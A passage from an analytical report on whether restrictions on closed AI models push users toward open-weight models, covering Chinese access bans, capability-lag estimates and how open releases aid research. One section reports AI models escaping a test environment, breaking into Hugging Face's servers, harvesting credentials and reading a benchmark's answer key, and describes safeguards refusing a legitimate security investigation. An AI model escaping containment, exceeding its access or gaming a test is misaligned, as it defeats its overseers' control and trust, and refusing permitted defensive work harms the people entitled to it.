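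Zhipu responded the next day by telling Claude's API customers that they could move to its GLM-4.5 model by replacing one web address in their software, according to Telecomlive's *China's AI startup Zhipu offers plan for Claude AI users to migrate* (2025). GLM-4.5 was an open-weight model, unlike ERNIE the year before, but customers who followed these instructions were still using Zhipu's hosted service. This kind of move matters more to the backfire argument than a download does, because the customer pays the open developer. The move does not itself make the model harder to control, since Zhipu had already published the weights.

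Some users lost access to Claude in a coding tool because of who owned the tool. Trae, which ByteDance runs from Singapore, removed Claude once Anthropic enforced its ban on Chinese-controlled entities, according to Chang and Hsiao in *Anthropic bans Chinese-controlled entities from accessing Claude models*. Trae users in countries that Anthropic serves could still subscribe to Claude directly, unless they worked for a Chinese-owned company.

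Many people in China kept using Claude. A month after the announcement, KrASIA's *Anthropic's China ban seen as low impact* (2025) reported that users were still reaching it through relay sites, which forward requests, while Z.ai (Zhipu) and Moonshot tried to win over those who had lost access. In January 2026 the writer Afra Wang met a few dozen AI developers in Shanghai, Hangzhou and nearby Liangzhu. None of them was using a Chinese coding tool, and they mentioned Claude most often. Wang, quoted in ChinAI's *Claude Code's Future in China?* (2026), acknowledged that confirmation bias had probably affected this result.

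Large companies, including Ant Financial and ByteDance, were also getting round the rule through cloud services, Singapore subsidiaries or VPNs, according to The Decoder's *Claude Code's complicated China problem involves bans on both sides*. In October 2026, IANS's *Underground market for Anthropic’s Claude surges in China to circumvent blockage* described a rapidly growing trade in which brokers resold access to Claude accounts. No one knows how much of Chinese demand these routes met, partly because people who break a company's terms have reason to hide it.

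An employer's ban may have done more to move Chinese programmers off Claude than Anthropic's rule did. In July 2026, Alibaba told its employees to delete Claude software and promoted its own coding tool, Qoder, after users found hidden code in Anthropic's Claude Code that could identify people in China. An employer can enforce a ban more easily than a foreign supplier can because it controls its staff's computers. One popular commenter predicted that all of China's main technology companies would follow by the next Monday, but Jeff Ding, the political scientist who writes ChinAI, found that they had not.

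Ding also doubts the research firm IDC's estimate that Qoder has 47.6 percent of China's AI coding market, which suggests a large shift to domestic tools. Ding suspects that the figure comes from surveys of companies and misses employees who use Claude Code instead of the tool their company provides. The same commenter wrote that programmers at the big companies had rarely used their employers' coding tools, but expected a ban to improve the tools by forcing programmers to use them and give feedback. If that happens, Alibaba's ban would strengthen a domestic product, though its users would still depend on the company that runs it.

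### Refusals and the Hugging Face intrusion

Users can also lose access to a closed model for one task while it works normally for everything else. Safeguards against hacking block requests largely based on their content, so they can block a security team investigating an attack, because the team has to send much the same content as an attacker would.

Hugging Face ran into this problem in July 2026, when OpenAI models that had escaped a test environment broke into its servers. The models uploaded a dataset rigged to run commands, collected login credentials and moved through several internal clusters over a weekend. According to *OpenAI Models Hack Hugging Face*, they used the access to read the answer key to a test called ExploitGym.

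To work out what an intruder had done, Hugging Face's security team wanted AI agents to read a log of more than 17,000 events. The company's *Security incident disclosure* (2026) explains that the team first tried frontier models through commercial APIs. The providers' safeguards blocked the requests, which contained large amounts of real attack commands and malicious code. *OpenAI Models Hack Hugging Face* identifies the models as Claude Opus and Fable. The team then ran GLM-5.2 on Hugging Face's own machines and finished in hours what would usually have taken days. This also kept the attacker's data, and the credentials referenced in it, inside the company.

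This is an unusually clear example of displacement. The team switched to GLM-5.2 because the closed models it tried first refused, not because GLM-5.2 was cheaper. The Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists (2026) likewise stresses that Hugging Face used a Chinese model only after trying American ones. The case also shows that an open model can replace a stronger closed one if it is good enough at the task, which here was analysing logs.

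This is still a single incident at an unusual company. Hugging Face's business is hosting open models, so its staff knew how to run one and had the hardware, and the company had a commercial interest in the story. It did not report how many closed models it had tried or whether it had asked the providers for an exemption, and it gave no sign that it would stop using closed models for other work. Anthropic had brought Fable 5 back two weeks earlier with a stricter classifier, so the incident may have happened when refusals were especially common, although the safeguards on Opus also stopped the team.

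The incident is also poor evidence about which models criminals prefer, because the intruder had escaped from a closed-model developer's own tests. When Hugging Face complained that safeguards blocked its defenders while no usage policy bound the attacker, it thought the attacker was using either a hosted model with its safeguards bypassed or an unrestricted open-weight model.

Hugging Face wrote that the episode was "not an argument against safety measures on hosted models", and advised defenders to choose and check a model they can run themselves before they need it. Most companies would find this harder than Hugging Face did. A reader commenting on the disclosure asked whether a much smaller model would be enough for a company without expensive hardware, and the answer will determine how many defenders can follow the advice.

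Closed providers could also remove this reason for switching by checking security teams in advance and relaxing the safeguards for them. Anthropic already did something similar for its Project Glasswing partners. But this requires providers to know who their customers are, which some customers object to.

### Identity checks, price rises and retirements

In the first half of 2026, Anthropic began asking some customers for a government photo ID and a picture of themselves. The Information reported that the co-founder of a Beijing start-up lost access to Claude Code the week the checks began. The co-founder did not know whether the checks were the cause, but was using OpenAI's Codex by the weekend. OpenAI's models are also closed and barred to customers in China, but they were easier to reach because OpenAI did not require identification.

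A second person refused to go through the identity check and chose open models instead. In *There is minimal downside to switching to open models*, Marble (2026) expected to be somewhat less productive in the short term, but was already set up to run open models locally and in the cloud, and thought that they trailed the leaders by only a few months. Marble would feel less comfortable sending clients' confidential data to the services that host open models, and said that running a model oneself tends to be expensive, complicated or slow. The essay describes a plan, so it can't show whether the switch worked or lasted.

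Price rises are restrictions only in a loose sense, since anyone who will pay can still use the model, but they can shift a lot of usage to other models. The American cryptocurrency exchange Coinbase moved much of its AI use to GLM and Kimi because of soaring fees, according to Nikkei Asia's *Chinese AI usage by US firms soared after Mythos restrictions*. The headline links the June surge in American use of Chinese models to the government's order, but Coinbase's reported reason was cost. For such a company, a restriction may only hasten a switch it would have made anyway.

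Closed developers also retire old models. A business must then retest its product on another version, which gives some customers a reason to move to open weights. However, developers usually give notice and offer a newer model, and upgrading is normally less work than changing supplier. No published study appears to measure how many customers move to open weights for this reason.

### When displacement is strong

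Four conditions seem to make people more likely to replace a restricted closed model with an open one: the open model is nearly as good for their task, switching takes little money or effort, the restriction is long or unpredictable, and it is hard to get around. The table compares the main cases.

| Restriction | Open substitute | Cost of switching | Length | Ways round | Best-documented response |
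|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Italy's ChatGPT ban, 2023 | None close to ChatGPT | High | About four weeks, unknown at the start | VPNs, Tor | Getting round the ban |
| OpenAI's block on China, 2024 | Developers doubted it | Lower with free transfer help | Indefinite | Azure, VPNs, resellers | Continued use of OpenAI's models |
| Anthropic's exclusion of Chinese-owned firms, 2025 | GLM-4.5 for some tasks | One changed address for API customers | Indefinite | Subsidiaries, cloud services, relay sites | Continued use of Claude |
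| Refusals at Hugging Face, 2026 | GLM-5.2 | Low for a company with its own hardware | Unknown, during an emergency | None that the team reported | A self-hosted open model |

Only the Hugging Face case meets all four conditions. Four cases are too few to show how much each condition matters, but they help explain how the conditions work.

Whether a substitute is good enough depends on the task and the user. *Who Does Withholding Delay?* (Commey, 2026) defines a substitute's adequacy for a particular capability over a particular period. A model may be good enough to find vulnerabilities, for example, but not to reconstruct an incident or install a fix. General test scores can therefore mislead. An open model well behind the frontier may replace a closed one for routine work, and an open model that nearly matches the closed one on average may fail at the task a customer needs done.

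A customer who moved to GLM-4.5 by changing a web address could go back to Claude just as easily if Anthropic lifted its restrictions. Customers who have bought hardware, adapted an open model to their own data or rebuilt a product around it will probably stay away longer, but fewer customers will switch when it takes that much money or work.

The effect of a restriction depends partly on whether it lasts longer than the user can wait. Many Italians could wait a few weeks for ChatGPT, but Hugging Face could not wait a few days during an attack. A long restriction also gives people time to organise ways round it, as they have in China, where the trade in Claude access is growing. When a restriction is unpredictable, people have less time to prepare for it and more reason to keep a backup.

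Ways round a restriction compete directly with open models, and Commey's model provides a simple way to see how. Commey built it to study whether withholding a model delays defenders more than attackers, but the same reasoning applies to ordinary customers. Each user has several possible routes to a substitute, such as a reseller, a competitor's model or an open release. Each route *j* opens up at a random time, with a constant rate λ*ⱼ*, so the average wait for that route is 1/λ*ⱼ*. If the routes are independent, the user gets a substitute at the combined rate λ₁ + λ₂ + …, and the chance that an open model arrives first is

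λ(open) / (λ₁ + λ₂ + …).

Suppose, for illustration, that finding a reliable reseller takes two weeks on average, a rate of 26 a year, and that an adequate open model takes six months to appear, a rate of 2 a year. The open model then comes first in 2 cases out of 28, or about 7 percent. If enforcement improves until finding a reseller also takes six months, the share rises to 50 percent. The formula describes only which route opens first, and a user may switch later because of price or reliability.

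Stricter enforcement can move more developers from closed models to open ones. If Anthropic's identity checks shut down resellers, they could push more Chinese developers towards open models than the 2025 rule did, unless closed rivals such as Codex remain easy to reach. A restriction that is easy to get round does little to strengthen open models, but it also does little to keep the closed model from people who would misuse it.

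## How far open models trail closed ones

The open-closed lag is the time between the release of a closed model and the release of an open-weight model that performs as well. A short lag makes displacement more likely, because a user who loses a closed model gives up little by switching to an open one. It also limits what a restriction can achieve, since anyone can soon download a model with the same abilities. Most estimates of the lag in general ability during 2026 fall between two and eight months.

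The June order lasted 18 days, so it ended long before open developers could match Fable 5. Users who wanted an open replacement had to accept a weaker model. In June, GLM-5.2 scored 51 on the Intelligence Index, a combined benchmark score from the company Artificial Analysis, and Fable 5 scored 60. *How far behind is open-source AI?* (yaroslavvb, 2026) reports that GLM-5.2 had reached the level of GPT-5.4, a closed model 3.4 months older.

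Such figures measure how long ago closed models reached the level of today's best open model. Estimating how long open models will take to match today's best closed model requires a forecast, and the answer can be quite different.

### Matching scores and release dates

The simplest way to measure the lag is to take an open model's score, find the first closed model that scored at least as high, and count the time between the two releases. Raschka (2026), in *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?*, applied this method on 3 December to releases since May 2024, counting from the day each developer published its weights. The scores come from the Progress Index, which Artificial Analysis' *AI Trends* describes as a statistical estimate of general capability across its tests. The Progress Index puts old and new models on one scale, unlike the Intelligence Index, whose tests change from version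 to version.

| Open-weight model | Developer's country | Weights published | Lag at release |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 405B | United States | July 2024 | 71 days |
| DeepSeek-R1 | China | January 2025 | 130 days |
| Kimi K3 | China | 27 July 2026 | 95 days |
| Kimi K3.1 Pro | China | 4 November 2026 | 64 days |
| Amazon Ergo | United States | 1 December 2026 | 175 days |

An open model's lag grows by one day each day after its release. Kimi K3.1 Pro was 64 days behind Claude Fable 5.1 on 4 November and 93 days behind on 3 December. It was still the best open model on that later date, with 337 points against 368 for Anthropic's newer Fable 5.2. The earlier Kimi K3 was 95 days behind when its weights came out and, counted the same way, 194 days behind the day before K3.1 Pro's release. A lag measured on the launch day of a strong open model is therefore near its smallest, and someone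 who loses access to a closed model at another time will usually face a longer one.

### Epoch AI's combined index

The research group Epoch AI avoids this problem by averaging the lag over many days. Its Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI) combines results from many benchmarks, or standard tests, into one number for each model. The blogger scaling01 (2026), in *Have Chinese AI Models Caught Up to the US Frontier?*, explains the method. Each benchmark has a difficulty *d*, which is the ability a model needs to score 50 percent, and a slope *s*, which describes how sharply scores rise with ability. A model with ability *c* should then score

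1 / (1 + e^(−*s*(*c* − *d*))).

Epoch finds the values of *c*, *d* and *s* that best fit all the known scores at once, so it can place a model on the scale even if the model has not taken every test. The formula can also convert a gap in points into a difference in benchmark scores. Suppose an open model scores 50 percent on some benchmark and a closed model is 8 points higher on the scale. The closed model should score 69 percent if the slope is 0.1 and 92 percent if it is 0.3.

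For each day from 1 January to 28 May 2026, Epoch took the best open model available and found the most recent date on which the best closed model had not been significantly better. The average lag was four months. The average gap in ability was 8 points, about the difference between GPT-5 and GPT-5.5.

"Not significantly better" is a lenient standard. Epoch recalculated the index on many random resamples of the benchmark data and counted an open model as having caught up if it beat the closed one in at least 5 percent of the resamples. When Epoch required the open model's best estimate to be higher than the closed model's, the average lag rose to six months.

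Moonshot's Kimi K2.6 scored 151.6 when it came out on 20 April 2026. Google's Gemini 3 Pro, released on 18 November 2025, scored 153.5, so on best estimates K2.6 was at least five months behind. But the uncertainty range for K2.6 runs from 148 to 159, so it may have equalled Gemini 3 Pro or even a later model. Six months is probably the more useful figure for a displaced user, who needs a replacement that is likely, not just possibly, as good.

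### Time horizons

METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* uses a measure that is easier to picture. METR, a research organisation that tests AI systems, pays skilled professionals to complete tasks in programming, machine learning and cybersecurity, and records how long they take. AI agents then attempt each task six times. METR fits a curve that predicts an agent's chance of success from how long the task takes a person. A model's 50 percent time horizon is the task length at which the curve predicts a 50 percent chance of success.

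The horizon measures how hard a task is, not how long the AI works on it. A model succeeds half the time on average at tasks of that length, but its success rate varies from task to task. GPT-5 had a horizon of about 2 hours and 17 minutes, and among tasks that take people between 90 minutes and three hours, it always succeeded on about a third, always failed on another third, and had mixed results on the rest.

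In September 2026 Mozilla fitted trends to METR's data and found that open models were 4.4 months behind. It estimated that the horizon of closed models doubles every 5.5 months. If horizons double every *D* months and open models are *L* months behind, closed models can handle tasks 2^(*L*/*D*) times as long. With Mozilla's figures, that is

2^(4.4/5.5) = 2^0.8 ≈ 1.74.

Mozilla puts the horizon of Claude Opus 4.6 at about 12 hours. An open model 4.4 months behind would have a horizon of 12/1.74, or about 7 hours. Mozilla concludes that both open and closed models can do tasks under eight hours and that neither can do tasks over twelve. These cutoffs are too sharp, because success rates fall gradually as tasks get longer. A model with a 7-hour horizon will fail many 5-hour tasks, and one with a 12-hour horizon will complete some that take 15 hours.

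The same lag can also mean different gaps in ability, depending on how fast models are improving. scaling01 estimates that the length of tasks models can complete doubles about every four months. At that rate, a 4.4-month lag would mean that closed models can complete tasks about 2.1 times as long (2^(4.4/4)) as open models can. The blogger thezvi writes in *On Kimi K3* that open models in 2026 are fewer months behind than before, "but the months are denser now".

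Mozilla estimates that the horizon of open models doubles every 3.9 months, compared with 5.5 months for closed ones. If both trends continued, open models would gain about 0.075 doublings a month on closed ones (1/3.9 − 1/5.5) and close the current gap of 0.8 doublings in about 11 months.

There is too little data to rely on this projection. METR's log of updates through May 2026 mentions only a few open models, and the latest of them, Kimi K2 Thinking, dates from November 2025. The longest horizons are also the least certain. METR warns that its tasks cannot reliably measure horizons above 16 hours, and only 31 of the 228 tasks take people eight hours or more (METR, 2026).

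### Conflicting estimates for Kimi K3

Estimates of how far a single open model trails closed ones can vary by a factor of four. For Kimi K3, they range from less than two months to six months. Lambert's figure, from Interconnects, and thezvi's are both judgements. Lambert's is for the gap after K3's release. Before the release, Lambert thought the gap was six to nine months.

| Estimate | Based on | Months behind |
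|---|---|---|
| scaling01 | Intelligence Index | 1.2–1.6 |
| Raschka | Progress Index | 3.1 |
| Lambert | Judgement | 3–5 |
| scaling01 | Preliminary ECI | 4.4–5.3 |
| thezvi | Judgement | At least 4, probably 6 |

A small part of the difference comes from the starting date. scaling01 counts from Moonshot's announcement of K3 on 16 July, while Raschka counts from the publication of the weights 11 days later. Counting from the later date would add about 0.4 months to both of scaling01's estimates.

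The choice of tests matters more. Agent tasks and short coding problems make up 58 percent of the Intelligence Index, according to scaling01, and K3 is especially good at these. The Decoder's *Moonshot's Kimi K3 outperforms Fable 5 in frontend code* reports that K3 ranked first when people judged models' website code, ahead of Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol. But K3 scored only about 39 percent on the hardest level of FrontierMath, a test of expert mathematics. scaling01 notes that K3 still trailed GPT-5.2 Pro on FrontierMath. That model was seven months old, so K3's lag in mathematics was more than seven months.

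### Benchmark training, professional work and safeguards

Developers can train a model to do well on public benchmarks without making it equally good at other work. Epoch reports that open models tend to do worse than closed ones on private benchmarks, whose questions developers cannot see. It thinks this is probably because developers of open models train harder towards the public ones. thezvi also expects K3 to do less well in practice than on benchmarks, and notes that its scores come from its highest effort setting, at which it typically uses many more tokens than Fable 5 or Sol in similar tests.

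CAISI (2026), the US government's testing centre, found a longer lag than Epoch did. In April it put DeepSeek V4 Pro about eight months behind the frontier, based on nine benchmarks. It described two of them as held out and uncontaminated, and these private tests may explain part of the difference. CAISI also tested cyber skills, where Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* puts open models six to seven months behind.

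Open models also trail in professional work. Mozilla reports that Fable 5 led K3 by 92 Elo points on GDPval-AA, a test of expert knowledge work. Under the usual Elo formula, that lead means Fable's work would win about 63 percent of direct comparisons. Moonshot's model card for K3 puts the lead at 61 points in late July, or about 59 percent. DeepSeek's V4 Pro had a more serious weakness with long documents. In Mozilla's comparison of how well models find several facts in a million tokens of text, V4 Pro scored 41 percent and Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro scored 89 percent.

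Results on long programming tasks are mixed. According to Moonshot's model card, K3 scored below Fable 5 on FrontierSWE (81.2 to 86.6) but above it on SWE-Marathon (42 to 35). Moonshot ran the SWE-Marathon comparison itself and reports that Fable 5's safeguards routed work to an older model on 35 percent of the tasks, which may have lowered its score. The result is therefore a poor measure of Fable 5's ability, though it fairly reflects what a customer gets. People whose work often triggers safeguards, such as Hugging Face's security team in July, lose less by switching to an open model than general rankings suggest.

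An open model may score below its real ability if the company hosting it makes a mistake. To test one, METR has to find an outside company that will run it correctly and keep none of the test data. METR checks for hosting mistakes, but less careful testers could overstate how far open models trail closed ones.

### The lag behind unreleased models

Raschka and Epoch compare open models with closed ones that the public can use. Closed labs sometimes have better models they have not released, and open models lag further behind those.

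Anthropic's staff had access to a version of Mythos Preview from 24 February 2026, and on 7 April the company offered the model to selected partners through Project Glasswing. The public got nothing comparable until Fable 5 in June. scaling01 estimated that Mythos Preview would score 161 on the ECI, about the same as Fable 5's 160. In July, scaling01 projected that Moonshot and Z.ai would reach that level in late December, nearly nine months after the April release to partners.

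Open developers seem to have been faster. On Raschka's figures, Kimi K3.1 Pro, whose weights came out on 4 November, scored higher than Fable 5. If the ECI estimates are right and the two indexes agree, an open model roughly matched Mythos Preview within seven months of the April launch, and just over eight months after Anthropic's staff first used it. This is still much longer than the 64 days between K3.1 Pro and the public model it matched. When a lab withholds its best model, an open equivalent will therefore probably take longer to appear than the usual estimates of the lag suggest.

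### Whether the lag is shrinking

Many people concluded from K3 that open models had nearly caught up. The day after Moonshot announced the model, Axios wrote in *China just erased America's AI lead* (2026) that K3 had "reset the AI race overnight". Until then, US policymakers had taken comfort in estimates that China was six to twelve months behind.

In *Are Open Models Catching Up?*, Cloutier, Kan and colleagues (2026) find that open models took half as long to catch up with closed ones in each era of language models as in the one before. They identify three eras: early scaling, reasoning and agents. They ran a different set of benchmarks for each. Each era begins when a closed lab makes an advance. Other developers then work out how it was done, sometimes with the help of distillation, and close the gap.

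Other evidence suggests that the gap is not steadily narrowing. Epoch AI estimated an average lag of three months and a gap of 7 points for January 2023 to October 2025, and both were slightly larger in early 2026, though its newer estimate ends before GLM-5.2 and K3 came out. Raschka's figures for lag at release show no steady trend, since K3 was further behind in July 2026 than Llama 3.1 had been two years earlier. scaling01 forecasts that Chinese models will overtake American ones in late 2027 on the Intelligence Index but never on the ECI.

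The two sides are partly describing different things. In Mozilla's words, the gap "resets every release cycle". A strong open release shortens the lag, and the next closed release opens a new gap. If closed labs also start new cycles sooner, open developers could be catching up faster within each cycle while the average lag stays about the same. The halving Cloutier and colleagues found rests on only three eras, and they acknowledge that choosing the leading models for each is subjective. A lasting reduction in the average lag is possible, but the evidence for it is still weak.

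Lambert thinks this disagreement matters less than it seems. Whether the lag is three, six or nine months, society has little time to prepare for a dangerous ability before open models have it too.

### Chinese and American open models

The short lag depends on Chinese developers. On 3 December, Kimi K3.1 Pro, the best Chinese open model, was 93 days behind the closed frontier, while Amazon's Ergo, the best American one, was 177 days behind. American open models were closer in July 2024, when Meta's Llama 3.1 was only 71 days behind at release.

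A company that rules out Chinese models for legal or security reasons therefore faces a lag of about six months. It would still have a capable substitute, since Ergo scored about as high as Fable 5, the model the June order had made unavailable.

If Chinese companies stopped publishing their best weights, the lag for everyone could approach the American figure. In July they seemed to be becoming more open. Lambert reports that Alibaba, which had usually kept its largest models closed, announced that it would publish the weights of Qwen 3.8. The same week, China's president, Xi Jinping, committed the country's AI industry to open source. But a company can reverse its release policy at any time, and the lag would then grow even if Chinese research went as well as before.

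### Hardware for Kimi K3

Kimi K3 was in practice a closed model for its first 11 days. When Moonshot announced it on 16 July, customers could use it only through the company's own services. The launch post promised the weights by 27 July, and Moonshot released them that day (Willison, 2026, *moonshotai/Kimi-K3*).

K3 has 2.8 trillion parameters, or weights. Most of them are divided among 896 groups called experts, and a small part of the model selects 16 of these for each token. Only about 104 billion parameters are active at a time, which reduces computation but not memory use, because the next token may need different experts and all of them have to be in memory. Storing 2.8 trillion numbers at four bits each takes 1.4 terabytes, and K3 keeps some parts at higher precision, which accounts for the rest of its 1.56-terabyte download.

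vLLM's *Kimi K3 Is Here* (2026), a guide from the makers of a popular program for running models, describes eight of Nvidia's B300 chips or eight of AMD's MI355X as the easiest way to run K3. With Nvidia's slightly older B200, it takes at least 16. Even on a server with eight B300s the model barely fits, which leaves little memory for keeping track of users' conversations. An organisation can run K3 this way, but it cannot serve many people at once. For full-scale use, Moonshot recommends systems with at least 64 accelerators, or AI chips, according to SemiAnalysis' *Inference Dashboard / Model*.

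Most people who want K3 will therefore rent it from a hosting company, and most who insist on running a model themselves will have to accept a weaker one. Mozilla found that the best model for a single server scored ten points below the top of the Intelligence Index, and the best model for a single chip scored 23 points below. The single-chip gap is more than twice the gap between GLM-5.2 and Fable 5 in June.

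## How open releases feed capability research

The fourth claim of the backfire argument is that stronger open releases speed up capability research. A release can do this in four ways. Other developers can copy the method behind the model, build on its weights instead of training from scratch, run experiments that a hosted service does not allow, or respond to the new competitor by cutting prices and releasing sooner. The first three clearly help developers behind the frontier, but it is much less certain that open releases make the frontier itself advance faster.

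### Copying a method: GRPO

The best-documented case of copying involves group relative policy optimisation (GRPO), a training method that DeepSeek published in February 2024. GRPO is a form of reinforcement learning, in which a model attempts tasks, software scores the attempts, and training makes high-scoring behaviour more likely.

Training needs a baseline to compare each score with, because a right answer means more on a hard question than on an easy one. An older method, proximal policy optimisation (PPO), which OpenAI researchers published in 2017, trains a second model called a critic to predict how well an attempt should score. The critic takes up memory and computing power. GRPO does without it. The model answers each question several times, and the average score of that group serves as the baseline. Each answer then gets an "advantage", which sets how strongly training reinforces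 or discourages it:

advantage = (answer's score − group's average score) / standard deviation of the group's scores.

Suppose a model answers a question eight times and is right twice, scoring 1 for each right answer and 0 for each wrong one. The average score is 0.25 and the standard deviation is 0.433. Each right answer has an advantage of 0.75/0.433, or about 1.73, and each wrong answer has one of about −0.58. Training therefore pushes the model more strongly towards each right answer than away from each wrong one. If seven of eight answers to an easier question are right, each right answer has an advantage of only 0.38. If the answers are all right or all wrong, every score equals the average and the model learns nothing from the question.

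*DeepSeekMath* (Shao, Wang and colleagues, 2024) applied GRPO, a reinforcement learning method, to a 7-billion-parameter model already trained extensively in mathematics. The model's score on MATH, a set of competition problems, rose from 46.8 to 51.7 percent. Its score on a Chinese-language test also rose, from 84.6 to 88.8 percent, although the reinforcement learning had used only English examples.

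These gains were useful but modest. In January 2025 DeepSeek applied GRPO to a much larger model and released the result, R1, with its weights and a paper on the method. One version, R1-Zero, learned to reason by reinforcement learning alone, and its score on a 2024 high-school mathematics competition rose from 15.6 to 71.0 percent during training. OpenAI had shown with o1 four months earlier that models improve greatly when they learn to reason at length before answering, but it had kept its method secret. DeepSeek gave other developers a method for getting similar results.

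*Reasoning Beyond Limits*, a survey from March 2025, already describes SWE-RL, a Meta project that used GRPO to teach a model to repair software. A program scored each fix the model proposed by comparing it with the one human programmers had made. The model solved 41.0 percent of the problems in a human-checked version of SWE-bench, a test built from real software bugs. This was the best result for a medium-sized model at the time.

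Other researchers changed the formula. Dr. GRPO leaves out the division by the standard deviation, and DAPO discards questions on which every answer gets the same score. *GRPO, Dr. GRPO, and DAPO Are Three Operations on One Number* (2026) treats all three methods as different ways of handling the same standard deviation. In October 2026, researchers were still using the original method as a baseline. In *Improving Reasoning with Rollout Agreement for Group-Based Policy Optimization* (2026), a new variant scored an average of 55.5 percent on five mathematics tests with a model of 1.5 billion parameters. That was 6 points better than plain GRPO, with a 95 percent confidence interval of 1.6 to 10.6 points. The training run took 11 hours and 16 minutes, short enough for a small group to try many versions.

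At least one closed model was also trained with a modified form of GRPO. In June 2025 Mistral published a paper on that model, Magistral Medium, a reasoning model whose weights it kept private. Mistral is not one of the leading closed labs, though. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google publish little about how they train their models, so outsiders cannot tell how much they learned from DeepSeek. DeepSeek also borrowed from a closed lab, since it developed GRPO by modifying a method from OpenAI.

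### Building on published weights

The first stage of making a language model is pretraining, in which the model learns from trillions of tokens of text. This is usually the most expensive stage, and developers who start from someone else's weights can skip it.

Meta's first LLaMA models show how much computation researchers can save by starting from weights that are already trained. Meta offered the weights to approved researchers in February 2023, and they leaked to the public on 3 March, according to *Market Beliefs about Open vs. Closed AI* (2025). Ten days later, researchers at Stanford presented Alpaca, a version of the smallest LLaMA model that they had fine-tuned to follow instructions. They used 52,000 examples, generated with an OpenAI model for less than $500. Meta had used about 82,000 chip-hours to pretrain the smallest LLaMA model. The Stanford team fine-tuned it in three hours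 on eight chips of the same type, or 24 chip-hours, about 1/3,400 as much.

In the team's own small comparison, Alpaca did about as well as the OpenAI model whose answers it was trained on. But that model was several months old, and OpenAI released the far stronger GPT-4 the day after Alpaca appeared. Alpaca let a university group catch up with part of what OpenAI had achieved in 2022, but it did not advance the frontier.

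Developers now routinely build on each other's weights. When DeepSeek released R1, it also published six smaller models it had made by training Alibaba's Qwen and Meta's Llama models on R1's answers. Meta's SWE-RL combined DeepSeek's method with Llama weights. In March 2026 Cursor, an American company that sells an AI code editor, acknowledged that it had built its Composer 2 model on Moonshot's Kimi K2.5. A Cursor executive said that about a quarter of the computing behind the finished model had gone into the Kimi base and the rest into Cursor's own training. Starting from Kimi therefore saved Cursor a good deal of money.

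Open weights can also help developers who do their own pretraining. LLM360, a project of an Abu Dhabi university, pretrained its 70-billion-parameter model K2-V2 on 12 trillion tokens. It then generated the fine-tuning examples with OpenAI's open-weight gpt-oss-120b (Brand and Lambert, 2026).

Counts of derived models are large but hard to interpret. Alibaba said in April 2025 that developers had made more than 100,000 models from Qwen. *Position* (2025), which argues that labs should have to publish small versions of their frontier models, reports that more than ten community versions of LLaMA had each passed a million downloads. *The ATOM Report* (2026) compares about 1,500 leading open models by downloads, derived models and other measures, and finds that Chinese models overtook American ones in the summer of 2025 and then extended their lead. Totals like Alibaba's can include compressed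 copies and hobby projects as well as research, so they are better evidence of popularity than of scientific progress.

### Experiments that need the weights

Researchers who have a model's weights can record its internal activity, switch parts of it off, or retrain it and observe what changes. *The Use of Open Models in Research*, from CSET, a policy centre at Georgetown University, analyses more than 250 publications that needed the weights and sorts them into seven kinds of use. Michaelov, Arnett and colleagues (2026) point out in *How Open Must Language Models be to Enable Reliable Scientific Inference?* that the validity of many experiments depends on assumptions that researchers can justify only with information available for open-weight models.

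Open weights also let scientists repeat an experiment years later. *Critical Model Lifecycle Dependency for Scientific Progress* (Dong, Locatelli and colleagues, 2026) examined 74,029 papers on language processing from 2018 to June 2026. An AI model listed the models in each paper, and a hand check of 100 papers found the lists 94.6 percent accurate. About 20,600 papers used a closed model from OpenAI, Google or Anthropic. A third of these relied on at least one version that the company had since shut down. In 1,348 papers every such closed model was gone, so no one can rerun those closed-model experiments through an official service.

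These losses came from the ordinary retirement of old models. A government order to withdraw a closed model would interrupt research in the same way, but with less warning. Scientists therefore have a reason to prefer open weights even if they never need to look inside the model.

Two studies give counts for the three best-known open families. In *Who Uses Open-Weight Models?*, Dunivin (2026) searched 21 million scientific articles from all fields and identified 157,446 that had used a language model for research since January 2023. That total excludes papers that mention a model only in passing or used one to help with the writing. The table's 2026 figures combine Dunivin's counts of papers that used one family of models and papers that used several.

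| Model family | Language-processing papers, 2018 to June 2026 (Dong and colleagues) | Papers in all fields, January to June 2026 (Dunivin) |
|---|---|---|
| Llama (all Meta models in the first column) | 15,126 | 13,345 |
| Qwen | 8,788 | 21,555 |
| DeepSeek | 3,815 | 8,081 |

Llama leads the first column because that count includes several years when it had few rivals. In the first half of 2026, 48 percent of the papers that Dunivin identified used Qwen and 30 percent used Llama.

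Much of this is not capability research, such as a sociologist's use of Qwen to sort interview transcripts. A model family's popularity also depends on who is doing the research. In papers that used only one family, Dunivin estimates that researchers at Chinese institutions had 2.23 times the odds of choosing an open-weight model, after adjusting for date and field. Chinese institutions also accounted for 44 percent of the increase in open-weight use since 2023. Some of Qwen's rise therefore reflects Chinese scientists' preference for Chinese models and might have happened even if Qwen had been closed.

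Most of these experiments also use small models. Dong and colleagues report that the median open model in the language-processing papers had 8 billion parameters. Kimi K3 has 350 times as many. A method that works on a model small enough for a single chip may fail on a frontier model, and few academic groups can afford to test this.

Some results from open models transfer to closed ones. *Position* counts more than 60 peer-reviewed studies that used LLaMA-derived models for safety research, such as defending models against jailbreaks or interpreting their internals, and says that closed developers later adopted several of the methods. Experiments on open weights can therefore improve safeguards as well as capabilities.

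### Prices and release dates

An open release can push down rivals' prices even if they never download the model. In May 2024 DeepSeek released its V2 model and offered access to it at a very low price. Other Chinese companies cut their prices within weeks, and Alibaba lowered the price of one model by 97 percent. Any company with suitable hardware can host an open model, so it is difficult to charge much more than the cost of running it. Customers can use that price to bargain with closed providers. The analyst Patience (2026) argues in *Edition 15* that open-weight models can set the price without winning market share.

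*Market Beliefs about Open vs. Closed AI* cites some evidence for this competition, from research on a marketplace where the shares of open and closed models rose and fell with their relative prices and capabilities. Open models put less pressure on the prices of the most capable closed models, which have no open equivalent. In June 2026 many customers still chose Anthropic's models for their most demanding work, despite the much higher price.

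The effect on release dates is harder to establish. A week after R1 came out, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, welcomed the new competitor and wrote that the company would "pull up some releases". OpenAI released its next reasoning model, o3-mini, on 31 January 2025, but it had announced in December that the model would come out around the end of January, so R1 cannot have brought that date forward by much. DeepSeek later updated R1 and came close to the best closed models again, which Özcan and colleagues see as a sign that open and closed models are "advancing in a tight loop". But both sides would also release models often if each were working as fast as it could, regardless of what the other did.

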